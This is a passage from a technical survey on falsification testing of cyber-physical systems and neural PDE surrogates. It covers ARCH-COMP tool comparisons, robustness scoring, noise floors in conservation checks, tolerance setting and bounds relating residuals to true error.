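*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard example, a car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input is seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 and a score of about +0.4. The third point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already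 closing when the 20 seconds end. Full throttle throughout gives a peak speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2, which is a counterexample.

S-TaLiRo and Breach are the established toolboxes for this loop, and Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. Many newer tools keep the loop but change how they choose the next input. The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares these tools on shared models. Eight tools took part in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). Each had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The table covers three requirements on the car, with inputs that are constant between set times. It gives the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs.

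| Tool and how it chooses inputs | Speed stays below 120 | Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | Speed stays below 50 if engine speed stays below 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (48) | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO: tests a fitted substitute model | 0 | 10 (31) | 4 (982) |
| CRLFal: reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee: picks which part of the formula to score | 8 (473) | 10 (40) | 10 (252) |
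| GLLMPro: asks a language model | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo: Bayesian optimization | 5 (1,132) | 10 (37) | 6 (782) |

The organizers did not name a winner, since no tool did best everywhere and some ran only part of the set. GLLMPro broke the speed limit on its first simulation in every run. Anyone who reads the names "throttle" and "speed" would try full throttle, while a random search has to draw many high values at once. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, which violated six of 21 requirements on the first simulation in every run and beat the best 2025 entries on 14. But it found no violation of four requirements, two of them on gear changes, within its budget of 100 simulations. Variable names help less with a neural simulator whose input is a field of thousands of values.

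No 2026 entry broke the requirement on a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. But a tool called FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, broke it in all ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. Part-X, a variant of Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of inputs that break a requirement. Its 95% confidence bounds were both zero for the condenser, and also for a requirement on the gaps between five cars that Part-X itself had broken in nine of ten runs. Testers should therefore check such bounds before relying on them.

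### Margins in different units

The minimum and maximum compare numbers without regard to their units. Suppose a rollout's mass drift, written as a fraction, must always stay below 0.01, and its temperature below 400 kelvin. At 340 kelvin the temperature margin is 60, while the drift margin can never exceed 0.01. The minimum therefore equals the drift margin until the temperature comes within about 0.01 kelvin of its limit. Until then the search works only on mass, even if the temperature limit would be easier to break. Writing the drift in percent would change that threshold, although the physics is the same.

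For requirements joined by "and", the tester can search for each one separately, because breaking any of them breaks the whole. This takes more runs but shows which limit failed. Requirements joined by "or" can't be split this way, because both parts must fail at the same time. The last requirement in the table has this form, since "if *A* then *B*" means "not *A*, or *B*". Its score is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the car's peak speed. If the engine peaks at 4,000, the score is 1,000 however fast the car goes. The score therefore guides the search only toward a slower engine, which usually slows the car too, but a counterexample needs a slow engine and a fast car.

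Dividing each margin by the range of its signal makes margins in different units easier to compare. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must be past position 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 with a battery above 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the raw score is 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100. After division, the position margin is 0.1 and a battery at 31 has a margin of 0.01, so the low battery now sets the score. But the tester has to know the ranges in advance, and a search may push a neural simulator far outside the ranges in its training data.

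*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) squashes every margin into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh, so that no single margin can dwarf the others. But tanh is almost flat for large margins, so a gradient search would barely move there. At a margin of 10, the slope is less than one hundred-millionth.

Other tools avoid comparing margins. ForeSee calculates a numeric score for selected parts of the formula, uses only true or false for the rest, and searches over which parts to select. On the engine-speed requirement, it needed about half as many simulations as random sampling. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) describes an earlier method for the same problem. That method also outperformed Breach on requirements that the researchers had not artificially rescaled.

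### Scores that do not change

A score can also stay the same over large regions of the input space. A car's gear takes only the values 1 to 4, so a small change in throttle usually leaves a gear requirement's score unchanged. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) concludes that a tool must also explore the system's possible behaviors without regard to the score. The competition results fit this conclusion, since random sampling took 48 simulations on the gear requirement and GLLMPro took 161. Neural simulators can produce the same effect. If a network replaces every negative density with zero, the margin for "density ≥ 0" is zero on all the inputs where it does so, however negative the original densities were.

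The minimum over time causes a milder version of the problem, since only the worst moment affects the score. An improvement at any other moment goes unnoticed, and a gradient passes back only through that one moment. A common remedy is to replace the minimum of the margins *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>m</sub>* with the smooth function

−(1/*k*) ln(e<sup>−*ka*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>−*ka<sub>m</sub>*</sup>),

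which approaches the minimum as *k* grows. With a smooth score, a tester can follow gradients back through a neural simulator's rollout, subject to the limits on long rollouts described earlier. *STLCG++* (2025) speeds up this calculation by working out the scores for all starting times at once.

But smoothing can make a satisfied requirement appear violated. If a requirement has a margin of exactly 1 at each of 100 time steps, its exact score is +1, while its smoothed score with *k* = 2 is 1 − ln(100)/2 ≈ −1.3. The tester should therefore recalculate the exact score of anything the search returns.

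### Searching in a learned model

When a simulation takes hours, some tools train a surrogate model and search that instead. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, tested a system in which a neural network controller holds a magnet above a coil. The magnet may stray from its target position, but it must return to within tolerance in two seconds and then stay there for a full second. They trained a separate network to predict the system's rates of change, fitted an explicit formula to that network, and used an optimizer to find the input with the lowest smoothed score. Then they ran that input on the original system. If the system met the requirement, they added the new run to the training data and retrained.

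For one counterexample, the search predicted a score of −2.13, and the original system scored −2.014. The method succeeded within four rounds in every run on two of the three requirements, and in six runs out of ten on the third. Kötz and colleagues also describe how an optimizer exploits any freedom it has. For example, if it could choose the length of the time steps, it would pick long ones whenever the resulting numerical error broke the requirement.

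*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a neural method, NNFal, that removes each false counterexample from the allowed inputs and searches again. This excludes only a single point, so the next search can return another false counterexample right beside it. Retraining on the new run, as Kötz and colleagues do, also corrects the model in the surrounding region. For the car, NNFal took 21 minutes to generate the data and four hours to train the network, so it saves time only if the original simulation is slow.

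ARCH-COMP 2026 also included five learned models, SB1 to SB5. Their developers trained each one on traces that obey a particular STL formula, and the tools then searched for inputs on which the model breaks that formula. The tools found violations in every model except SB2, though for SB1 the best tool succeeded in only three of ten runs. There appears to be no published search that tests a neural simulator of a physical system against conservation laws written in temporal logic.

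### Deciding whether the model or the system failed

A counterexample found in a learned model has two possible causes. Either the controlled system really fails on that input, or the model predicts its behaviour wrongly. If the requirement is a law that every correct solution obeys, such as conservation of mass in a closed box, only the model can be at fault. If it is a design limit, such as a maximum temperature in a reactor with a controller, the fault may lie in either. Running the same input in a trusted solver separates the cases:

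| Learned model | Trusted solver | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the limit | Breaks the limit | The controlled system fails on this input |
| Breaks the limit | Meets the limit | The learned model is wrong on this input |
| Meets the limit | Breaks the limit | A real failure that the search does not report |

The tester re-simulates only the inputs that the search returns, which catches false alarms but misses failures on inputs that looked safe. Finding them requires running the solver on some of those inputs too.

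If a controller reacts to what it observes, the tester needs two solver runs. In the first, the controller runs inside the solver and chooses its own actions, which shows whether the system fails. In the second, the solver replays the actions from the learned model's rollout, which shows how far off the model's predictions were for those actions. The first run can't reliably measure this because a small early prediction error could lead the controller to act differently in the model than in the solver, and the two trajectories would no longer be comparable.

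The tester should compare the sizes of the two scores as well as their signs. A model score of −0.02 and a solver score of +0.01 give opposite verdicts, but the model may be very accurate. By Donzé and Maler's guarantee, a predicted violation is real if the error in the model's margins is always smaller than the size of the score, so a score of −2 allows for much larger model errors than a score of −0.02. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues calculate the moment that determines the score, which they call the critical time. If the model and the solver diverged well before the critical time, the violation may result from accumulated error.

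Some learned models have no trusted solver to check whether a counterexample is real. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that when a world model generates a new situation, no recording exists to compare it with. These models also learn mostly from logged behaviour, so a search for failures easily leaves the range of actions in which they are reliable. A second learned model is a weak substitute for a solver because, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns, it may share the first one's errors. The survey describes a coarser test, WorldGym, which checks whether a learned simulator ranks robot controllers in the same order as trials on the real robot. A matching order supports using the simulator to choose between controllers, but it does not show whether any particular counterexample is real.

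## Telling real violations from numerical noise

A counterexample can also be false because of how the tester measured the violation. A method's measurement floor is the violation a tester would measure with it even for a correct solution.

### A correct flow with a measured divergence of 0.5%

Take a flow in a periodic box with sides of length 2π, with horizontal velocity *u* and vertical velocity *w*:

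*u* = sin 2*x* cos *y*, *w* = −2 cos 2*x* sin *y*.

Here ∂*u*/∂*x* = 2 cos 2*x* cos *y* and ∂*w*/∂*y* = −2 cos 2*x* cos *y*, so the exact divergence is zero everywhere. A tester who has only grid values estimates each slope from the two neighbouring points, a method called central differences. For a wave sin *kx* on a grid with spacing *h*, the estimate is

(sin *k*(*x* + *h*) − sin *k*(*x* − *h*)) / 2*h* = cos *kx* · sin(*kh*)/*h*.

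The true slope is *k* cos *kx*, so the method multiplies it by sin(*kh*)/(*kh*), which is about 1 − (*kh*)²/6. In this flow *k* is 2 along *x* and 1 along *y*, so the method reduces ∂*u*/∂*x* by a fraction 4*h*²/6 and ∂*w*/∂*y* by only *h*²/6. The two slopes no longer cancel, and the measured divergence reaches *h*²/2 times the largest value of ∂*u*/∂*x*. With 64 points per side, *h* is 0.098 and the divergence reaches 0.48% of that value. With 32 points it reaches 1.9%.

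The floor depends on the flow as well as the grid. For wave numbers *k* along *x* and *m* along *y*, it is roughly |*k*² − *m*²|*h*²/6. If *k* is 8 and *m* is 1, the floor on 64 points is 9.8%. If the two are equal, as in the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard test flow for numerical solvers, the errors cancel exactly. A tester who measured the floor on that flow alone would find only rounding error and set the tolerance too low for almost every other flow.

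### Rounding, interpolation and imperfect data

Neural networks usually calculate in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. A central difference divides the rounding error in the velocities by 2*h*, so this error grows as the grid gets finer, while the method's own error shrinks. For the example flow, the worst-case rounding error overtakes the method's error at about 1,400 points per side, and refining the grid beyond that makes the measurement worse.

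Moving a field to another grid adds its own error. Suppose the tester needs the velocities half a cell away from the original points in both directions and averages the four surrounding values to get them. Averaging flattens every wave slightly, which lowers the kinetic energy of the example flow by 1.2% on the 64-point grid. In an energy check, this loss would look like a simulator error.

Developers also often store only part of a solver's output. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues solved Burgers' equation in 500 time steps on 1,000 grid points, then kept every tenth step and every fifth point. A residual calculated from the stored data has a much higher floor than one calculated on the solver's own grid. They note that time-step error is especially hard to avoid because training fixes the network's time step.

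The training data may break the law too. Song, Shen and Liu (2021), in *Surrogate Model for Shallow Water Equations Solvers with Deep Learning*, checked how well a network that predicts steady river flow around bridge piers conserves mass in each mesh cell. The solver that produced the training data did not conserve mass exactly, which they attribute to rounding and truncation. The network's errors were similar in size, but larger outside the stretch of channel that the training data covered. They conclude that the network respects conservation of mass, but the comparison shows only that this check cannot distinguish the network from the solver within the training region.

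### Choosing a tolerance

When a relation holds exactly in the network's arithmetic, such as renumbering the nodes of a mesh, rounding error limits how small a violation can be detected. Li and colleagues used a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup> for renumbering in their cylinder-flow study. Their Fourier neural operators violated the shift relation by an average of about 10<sup>−7</sup> or less, as expected in single precision. They also suggest running the same input twice. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tolerance has to exceed any resulting difference.

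When the measurement involves derivatives, the tester can calculate a bound in advance. A central difference misses the true slope by at most *h*²/6 times the largest third derivative, so the floor of the divergence check is at most

(*h*²/6) · (max |∂³*u*/∂*x*³| + max |∂³*w*/∂*y*³|).

For the example flow this gives (8 + 2)*h*²/6, or about 1.7*h*², while the actual floor is *h*². The bound is too high because it ignores the partial cancellation. It must use third derivatives that correct solutions can have. If the tester takes them from the prediction instead, the large derivatives of a jagged prediction will inflate the tolerance.

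It is often simpler to measure some correct solutions in the same way as the predictions. Mou, Ammons and colleagues (2026) did this for water waves that oscillate in place, in *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator*. They computed 140 reference solutions with a method that reduces its own residual to rounding error. When they recalculated the residual from 101 stored times per solution, it was between 0.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> because of the finite differences in time. This measure therefore could not distinguish a prediction with a residual of about 10<sup>−5</sup> from a reference solution.

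A tester can also subtract the residual that the grid makes unavoidable. In *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations*, Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2026) subtract the squared residual of the finite element solution, which is the smallest their grid allows, from the squared residual of a prediction. The square root of the difference is the excess, so residuals of 5 and 3 give an excess of √(25 − 9) = 4. They prove that for predictions near the finite element solution, this excess is comparable to the prediction's distance from that solution.

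### Tolerances with a stated false-alarm rate

To set a tolerance that a new correct solution exceeds with probability at most *α*, the tester can measure the violations of *n* correct solutions and use the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest. The guarantee holds if the new solution comes from the same source as the others, because it is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. With 100 solutions, the tolerance is the 91st smallest violation for *α* = 10% and the largest for *α* = 1%. Setting *α* = 0.1% requires at least 999 solutions.

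Gopakumar and colleagues apply this method to the network's own predictions, so they need no solver runs. But about 10% of the predictions then exceed a 10% tolerance, however good or bad the network is. This suits their purpose of deciding which predictions to hand over to a solver. A tester who wants to know whether the network breaks a physical law has to take the tolerance from correct solutions instead.

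The false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole prediction, not to each cell separately. If each cell of a 64 × 64 grid has its own limit with a 10% false-alarm rate, about 410 of the 4,096 cells will exceed their limits in a typical correct solution. Gopakumar and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which divides each cell's residual by its usual spread and ranks whole predictions by their largest scaled residual. For Burgers' equation, the resulting limits were about 50 times wider than the cell-by-cell ones.

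### Why Li and colleagues postponed their mass test

The cylinder-flow study used a triangular mesh. Its divergence check treats the velocity as linear within each triangle, which causes errors wherever the velocity curves. With central differences, the curvature errors from the two sides cancel, but on triangles they generally do not, so the error floor falls only in proportion to the mesh size. Over nine mesh sizes, the researchers measured an exponent of 0.984, close to the theoretical value of 1.

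They also calculated the floor in advance for a regular mesh about as fine as the simulator's. They worked out the leading error for a test field with zero divergence and exactly known second derivatives. This gave a predicted floor of 1.337, within 0.5% of the measured 1.343. A separate upper bound stayed above the measured floor at every mesh size. They have no such bound for irregular meshes, which engineers mostly use.

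On the real cylinder mesh, even the solver's velocity field had substantial divergence. The researchers have not determined whether this comes from the measuring method, the solver, or flow data that really do not conserve mass. They therefore could not choose a tolerance for "the divergence is zero" that was sure to exceed the noise floor, and they postponed that test.

They instead compared the divergence of the prediction with that of the solver's field, and counted a failure if the ratio exceeded 1.5. Six versions of the network, each tested on nine time steps from each of three flow sequences, passed all 162 cases. In the pilot, the two divergences differed by less than 1%. Wider and deeper versions and a network of a different design also passed all 63 of their cases.

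These passes are weak evidence of conservation. The network predicts the change in velocity over one step and adds it to the current velocity, which comes from the solver. A network that always predicted no change would return the solver's field with its usual divergence, and would probably pass. In the fault tests, multiplying the network's output by factors from 1.1 to 4 also never triggered the check. The researchers describe the check as a guard against getting worse, not as a measurement of conservation.

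The difficulty comes from the measuring method and the mesh, not from conservation laws themselves. Fourier neural operators work on periodic grids, so the researchers could measure how much the total drifted in each solver run and use that as the noise floor. The predictions in the 24 failures already mentioned drifted by more than this. The researchers also report that a method based on the flow through each cell's faces gives a usable test of mass conservation.

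No tolerance makes a zero-divergence check valid for air flowing past a wing at near the speed of sound. The air's density varied by a factor of 2.25 across a typical field, so the divergence of the velocity should not be zero.

### Apparent mass conservation in blood-flow networks

A prediction can match the solver's divergence without the network having learned to conserve mass. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, tested this with networks that predict blood flow in the aorta. Nothing in the networks forces the flow to be divergence-free.

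They first tested the measuring method, which fits a linear velocity field to each point's 16 nearest neighbours. On artificial flows with a known divergence, its estimates matched the true values with a slope of 1.000. On a divergence-free flow, it gave a divergence of about 0.01, in units scaled by the flow speed and the point spacing. This rose to 0.03 when they added 2% random noise to the velocities, and to 0.12 with 10% noise.

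| Flow | Divergence of the correct field | Divergence of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 46 patients' aortas (five for testing) | 0.0021 | 0.0027 |
| Pulsing flow in a straight tube, with an exact solution | about 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

The network seems to conserve mass nearly as well as the solver on the patients' aortas, but in the straight tube its divergence is about a thousand times that of the exact solution. (Cieślak and Czyżewski put it at about a hundred times, which does not fit their own figures.) They conclude that the network copied the low divergence from its training data without learning conservation of mass.

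The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The researchers split the straight-tube flows into 24 for training, four for validation and six for testing, so they seem to have trained new networks for them. Those networks learned from data with almost no divergence, so copying the data should have given them low divergence too. A simpler explanation is that the networks were inaccurate, since they overestimated the flow speed three- to fivefold. The study also describes the value of 0.1 as ten times the floor at 10% noise, but that floor is 0.12, so random errors of about 10% across the points would produce the same divergence.

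The tester should measure the floor on correct solutions of the same problem, because it depends on how smooth the field is and how closely the points are spaced. Both correct fields in the table score well below 0.01, the floor on the artificial flow. With a threshold of 0.01, a prediction for the aortas would fail only if its divergence rose almost fivefold.

### Searching for the extremes of the noise

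A tolerance that works for one input can fail in a search. Suppose each correct prediction has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance through noise alone. After 100 independent inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. The evolutionary search in the heat exchanger study could try about 6,000 inputs for a single change. With that many, a false alarm is practically certain, and the search returns the worst one.

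If the noise is random and normally distributed, a higher tolerance can keep false alarms rare across a whole search. A tolerance 2.3 standard deviations above the average noise gives a 1% false-alarm rate for a single input. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% in a search of 6,000 inputs requires a tolerance 4.3 standard deviations above the average. The ranking method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it would need more than 100,000 correct solutions to meet the same 5% limit.

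But most numerical error is not random. It depends on the input in a regular way, so a search can climb it like any other score. Suppose a tester measures the example flow, sets the tolerance at 1%, and lets the search use waves with *k* up to 8 on the 64-point grid. Even for a perfect simulator, the search can reach a "violation" of 9.8% by choosing shorter waves. No correction for the number of tries prevents this. The tolerance has to exceed the largest floor over the whole feasible set:

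*τ* ≥ max<sub>*x* in *X*</sub> *v*<sub>correct</sub>(*x*),

where *v*<sub>correct</sub>(*x*) is the measured violation of the correct solution for input *x*. In general the tester can estimate this maximum by running a second search on the solver. The divergence check does not need a solver, because the tester can write down flows that are exactly divergence-free, as smooth or as fine as correct predictions can be, and search among those. If the maximum is too high for a useful test, the tester can choose a more accurate measuring method or exclude very fine waves from the feasible set.

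A search can also exploit the choice of points where the tester calculates the residual. *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bounds this sampling error. The true mean squared residual exceeds the mean measured at *M* random points by more than *B*√(ln(1/*ζ*)/(2*M*)) with probability at most *ζ*, where *B* is the largest possible squared residual. The same inequality limits how far the true mean can fall below the measured one, which matters for false alarms. With 10,000 points and *ζ* = 5%, the margin is about 1.2% of *B*.

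The bound applies to a single prediction fixed in advance. A search breaks this condition, because it favours inputs whose residual happens to be large at the sampled points. The tester can restore it by recalculating the residual at new points drawn after the search.

### Rechecking a counterexample

The most direct check is to run the solver on the input that the search found and measure the violation in its output the same way as in the network's prediction. This gives the noise floor for that input and usually takes one solver run. If the solver's violation is almost as large as the network's, the counterexample is probably numerical noise.

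A tester who has no solver can measure the same prediction with a more accurate formula. A fourth-order difference uses four neighbouring points instead of two, and its error for a wave is about (*kh*)⁴/30. The table shows the divergence computed with each formula for the example flow, as a percentage of the largest ∂*u*/∂*x*.

| Points per side | Central differences | Fourth-order differences |
|---|---|---|
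| 32 | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| 64 | 0.48% | 0.005% |
| 128 | 0.12% | 0.0003% |

If a 2% divergence comes from the prediction itself, it stays near 2% under both formulas, provided that the prediction is smooth on the scale of the grid. If it comes from the central differences, it almost vanishes under the fourth-order formula. A finer grid also separates the two cases, because halving the spacing cuts the error of central differences to a quarter. This is easiest with a DeepONet, which can predict the field at any coordinates. A Fourier neural operator can also run on a finer grid, but its prediction may change with the grid, in which case the tester would be measuring the divergence of a different field.

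If a violation is only slightly larger than rounding error, the tester can repeat the run in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. Rounding errors then shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions, while a violation caused by the weights stays the same.

Rechecking removes false alarms but does not recover violations that the measurement missed. If the predicted horizontal velocity alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one grid point to the next, the two neighbours of every point have the same value, so both the central difference and the fourth-order formula give zero divergence. A one-sided difference, which compares each point with the one beside it, reveals the fault. Its error floor is higher, roughly proportional to *h*, so the tester should run it as a separate check with its own tolerance.

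## When a violation bounds the true error, and when it cannot

Rechecking can confirm that a violation is real, but a 5% violation does not mean a 5% error. The error may be much smaller, or so large that the prediction is useless. For some equations, a theorem gives an upper bound on the error in terms of the residual. Checking a conserved total or a symmetry gives no such bound, because a prediction can satisfy either one exactly and still be wrong.

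### From residual to error in a linear problem

On a grid, a linear equation has the form *Au* = *f*. Here *u* is the correct solution, *f* holds the sources and boundary values, and the matrix *A* stands for the derivatives. If a network predicts *û*, the residual is

*r* = *Aû* − *f* = *Aû* − *Au* = *A*(*û* − *u*).

The error *e* = *û* − *u* is therefore

*e* = *A*<sup>−1</sup>*r*, so ‖*e*‖ ≤ ‖*A*<sup>−1</sup>‖ ‖*r*‖.

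The stability constant ‖*A*<sup>−1</sup>‖ is the largest possible ratio of the size of the error to the size of the residual. A tester who knows this constant can bound the error without knowing the correct solution.

The steady temperature *u* of a heated rod of length 1, with both ends held at zero, obeys −*u*″ = *f*. If the residual never exceeds *R*, the error at position *x* is at most *Rx*(1 − *x*)/2, and so at most *R*/8. The *R*/8 bound also holds for the two-dimensional version on a unit square, one of the test problems in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*. A verification program proved that the residual there never exceeds 0.0321. Dividing by 8 and adding the small error on the boundary gives a bound of 0.0040, and the measured error was 0.0018.

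For the five partial differential equations in that study, the bounds were 1.3 to 2.2 times the measured errors. But each certificate covers a single prediction and took roughly 35 to 83 minutes to compute, far too long for a search that scores thousands of candidates.

The ratio of residual to error also varies widely between kinds of error, which a single constant does not show. If the error in a periodic version of the rod problem is a wave with wave number *k*, the residual is *k*² times as large as the error. An error of 0.01 gives a residual of 0.01 when *k* = 1 and a residual of 1 when *k* = 10. A search for the largest residual will therefore tend to find inputs that cause fine ripples rather than inputs that shift the whole field. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, gives the general formula and warns that a small residual can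 coincide with large errors at the scales that matter most.

Multiplying the residual by *A*<sup>−1</sup> would remove this distortion. *PDE/PDF-Informed Adaptive Sampling for Efficient Non-Intrusive Surrogate Modelling* (van Halder, Sanderse and Koren, 2019) derives this formula to decide where a surrogate needs more solver runs, but then drops the inverse because it takes a lot of computation and the formula holds only for linear equations.

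### Weighting the residual for one quantity

An engineer may need only one number, such as the temperature at the middle of the rod. Becker and Rannacher (2001) survey a method for this case in *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*. They argue that a bound on the error in the whole field usually gives a poor bound on the error in that number, and that the stability constants are usually unknown. Their method instead weights the residual at each place by its effect on the number.

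Suppose the number is *J*(*u*) = ⟨*j*, *u*⟩, a weighted sum of the grid values. Solving the adjoint equation *A*<sup>T</sup>*z* = *j* gives the weights *z*, and then

*J*(*û*) − *J*(*u*) = ⟨*j*, *e*⟩ = ⟨*A*<sup>T</sup>*z*, *e*⟩ = ⟨*z*, *Ae*⟩ = ⟨*z*, *r*⟩.

For the temperature at the centre of the rod, the weight on the residual rises from 0 at each end to 0.25 at the centre. A residual of 1 over the middle tenth of the rod changes the centre temperature by 0.024, but the same residual over the tenth next to one end changes it by only 0.0025. Residuals of opposite sign can also cancel.

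The derivation holds however *û* was obtained, so it applies to neural networks, as Govoeyi and Richter (2026) point out in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*. In practice the result is an estimate, because the tester has to approximate *z*. Govoeyi and Richter train a second network for this, and they cite earlier work in which a very coarse approximation was good enough. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same identity to bound the solution at chosen points, with a separate term for the gap between the grid equation and the exact one.

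If only *f* changes between inputs, the same weights *z* work for the whole search and give the correct value directly, as *J*(*u*) = ⟨*z*, *f*⟩. If the coefficients of the equation also change, each candidate needs its own weights.

### Nonlinear problems

A nonlinear equation has no fixed matrix to invert, so *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (Singh, Cao and colleagues, 2026) linearizes the equation at the prediction *û*. The method solves *Dd* = −*R*(*û*), where *R* is the residual and *D* is its derivative at *û*, and takes *d* as an estimate of the correction that the prediction needs. This is one step of Newton's method. For example, if the equation is *u*² = 4 and the prediction is 2.2, the residual is 0.84 and the derivative is 4.4, so the estimated correction is −0.191. The true correction is −0.2.

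They prove that the average mistake in this estimate is at most a constant times the prediction's average squared error. The proof requires that *D* has a bounded inverse and does not change too quickly between the prediction and the solution.

Even then, the tester has to know which solution is correct. A prediction of −1.99 for the same equation has a residual of only −0.04 because it lies close to the other solution, −2. If the correct answer is 2, the error is almost 4. The ruler pressed from both ends has the same ambiguity.

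### When a vanishing residual guarantees convergence

Suppose a developer trains a series of networks whose residuals shrink towards zero. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* proves that the predictions then approach the solution if and only if they stay within a compact set of functions. Roughly, this rules out predictions that oscillate faster and faster from one network to the next.

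A small residual does not by itself guarantee a small error. For example, the only continuous solution of ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *f* = 0 for all *x* is *f* = 0. The functions sin *nx* have residuals of at most 2/*n*, which vanish as *n* grows, but they keep swinging between −1 and 1. A cap on the slope rules them out for large *n*, because the slope of sin *nx* reaches *n*. Given such a cap and a known stability constant, the paper also bounds the error when the tester has checked the residual only at sampled points. The bound is a constant times the sum of the largest sampled residual and a term that shrinks as the points get closer together.

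Whether the residual bounds the true error also depends on how the tester adds it up. The usual loss for a physics-informed network is the average squared residual inside the region plus the average squared error on its boundary. Bachmayr, Dahmen and Oster (2024), in *Variationally Correct Neural Residual Regression for Parametric PDEs*, show that this loss gives no certifiable error bound even for steady diffusion, partly because the boundary term is too weak.

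For example, let the error on a disc of radius 1 be *s<sup>k</sup>* cos(*kθ*)/√*k*, where *s* is the distance from the centre and *θ* the angle. The residual inside the disc is zero. The squared error integrates to π/*k* around the boundary, which vanishes as *k* grows, but the squared error in the gradient integrates to π over the disc for every *k*. The loss therefore approaches zero while the predicted heat flow stays wrong. Bachmayr and colleagues construct losses that remain proportional to the squared error.

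### Errors that build up over time

If the correct solution obeys ∂*u*/∂*t* = *Au*, a prediction with residual *r* obeys ∂*û*/∂*t* = *Aû* + *r*. Subtracting the two gives

∂*e*/∂*t* = *Ae* + *r*.

The residual keeps adding new error, and the equation carries the old error forward. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derive from this a bound for physics-informed networks:

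‖*e*(*t*)‖ ≤ *M*e<sup>*ωt*</sup>‖*e*(0)‖ + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *M*e<sup>*ω*(*t*−*s*)</sup>‖*r*(*s*)‖ d*s*.

The constants *M* and *ω* depend on the equation, not the network. Suppose *M* = 1, the prediction starts out correct and the residual stays at 0.01. At *t* = 10, the error bound is 0.01 if *ω* = −1, 0.1 if *ω* = 0, and 220 if *ω* = 1.

In their tests, the bound held for a drifting pattern up to *t* = 8, although the network had trained only up to *t* = 4. For a fluid flow, the bound was about 100 times the actual error, and it was not guaranteed because the network kept the flow only approximately divergence-free. For a wave equation from quantum physics, they estimated *M* by trying random inputs and found that it was at least 164. Random inputs can only give a lower limit on *M*, so a bound that uses this estimate is not guaranteed either.

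Damping makes the problem easier. Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, show that if a system damps disturbances at rate *λ*, the error after each step of length Δ*t* satisfies

*e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ≤ (1 − *λ*Δ*t*)*e<sub>n</sub>* + Δ*t*‖*r<sub>n</sub>*‖.

If the residual is constant, the bound settles at ‖*r*‖/*λ*. The error depends on past residuals, so they monitor a rollout with a running average of the residual. In one test on Burgers' equation, this average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error, compared with 0.744 for the current residual.

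The inequality applies to the error after subtracting its spatial average. Diffusion in a periodic box does not damp that average, so an error in the total can keep growing while the rest of the error levels off. A check on total mass measures exactly this average error.

### A wave that moves at the wrong speed

The equation ∂*u*/∂*t* + ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0 moves any pattern to the right at speed 1 without changing its shape. On a ring of length 2π, a wave that starts as sin *x* becomes sin(*x* − *t*). Suppose a simulator moves every pattern at speed 1.05 and predicts sin(*x* − 1.05*t*). Its residual is

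−1.05 cos(*x* − 1.05*t*) + cos(*x* − 1.05*t*) = −0.05 cos(*x* − 1.05*t*),

which is 5% of the size of the wave. Its error is

sin(*x* − 1.05*t*) − sin(*x* − *t*) = −2 sin(0.025*t*) cos(*x* − 1.025*t*),

so the relative error is 2|sin(0.025*t*)|. At *t* = 20, this is 2 sin 0.5, or about 96%.

Moving a pattern does not change its size, so *M* = 1 and *ω* = 0. Because the prediction also starts out correct, Hillebrecht and Unger's bound is *t* times the residual, or 100% at *t* = 20. To guarantee an error below 1% at that time, the tester would need a residual below 0.05%. By *t* = 126, the predicted wave is a full lap ahead of the true one, so the error is back near zero, but the bound is about 630%.

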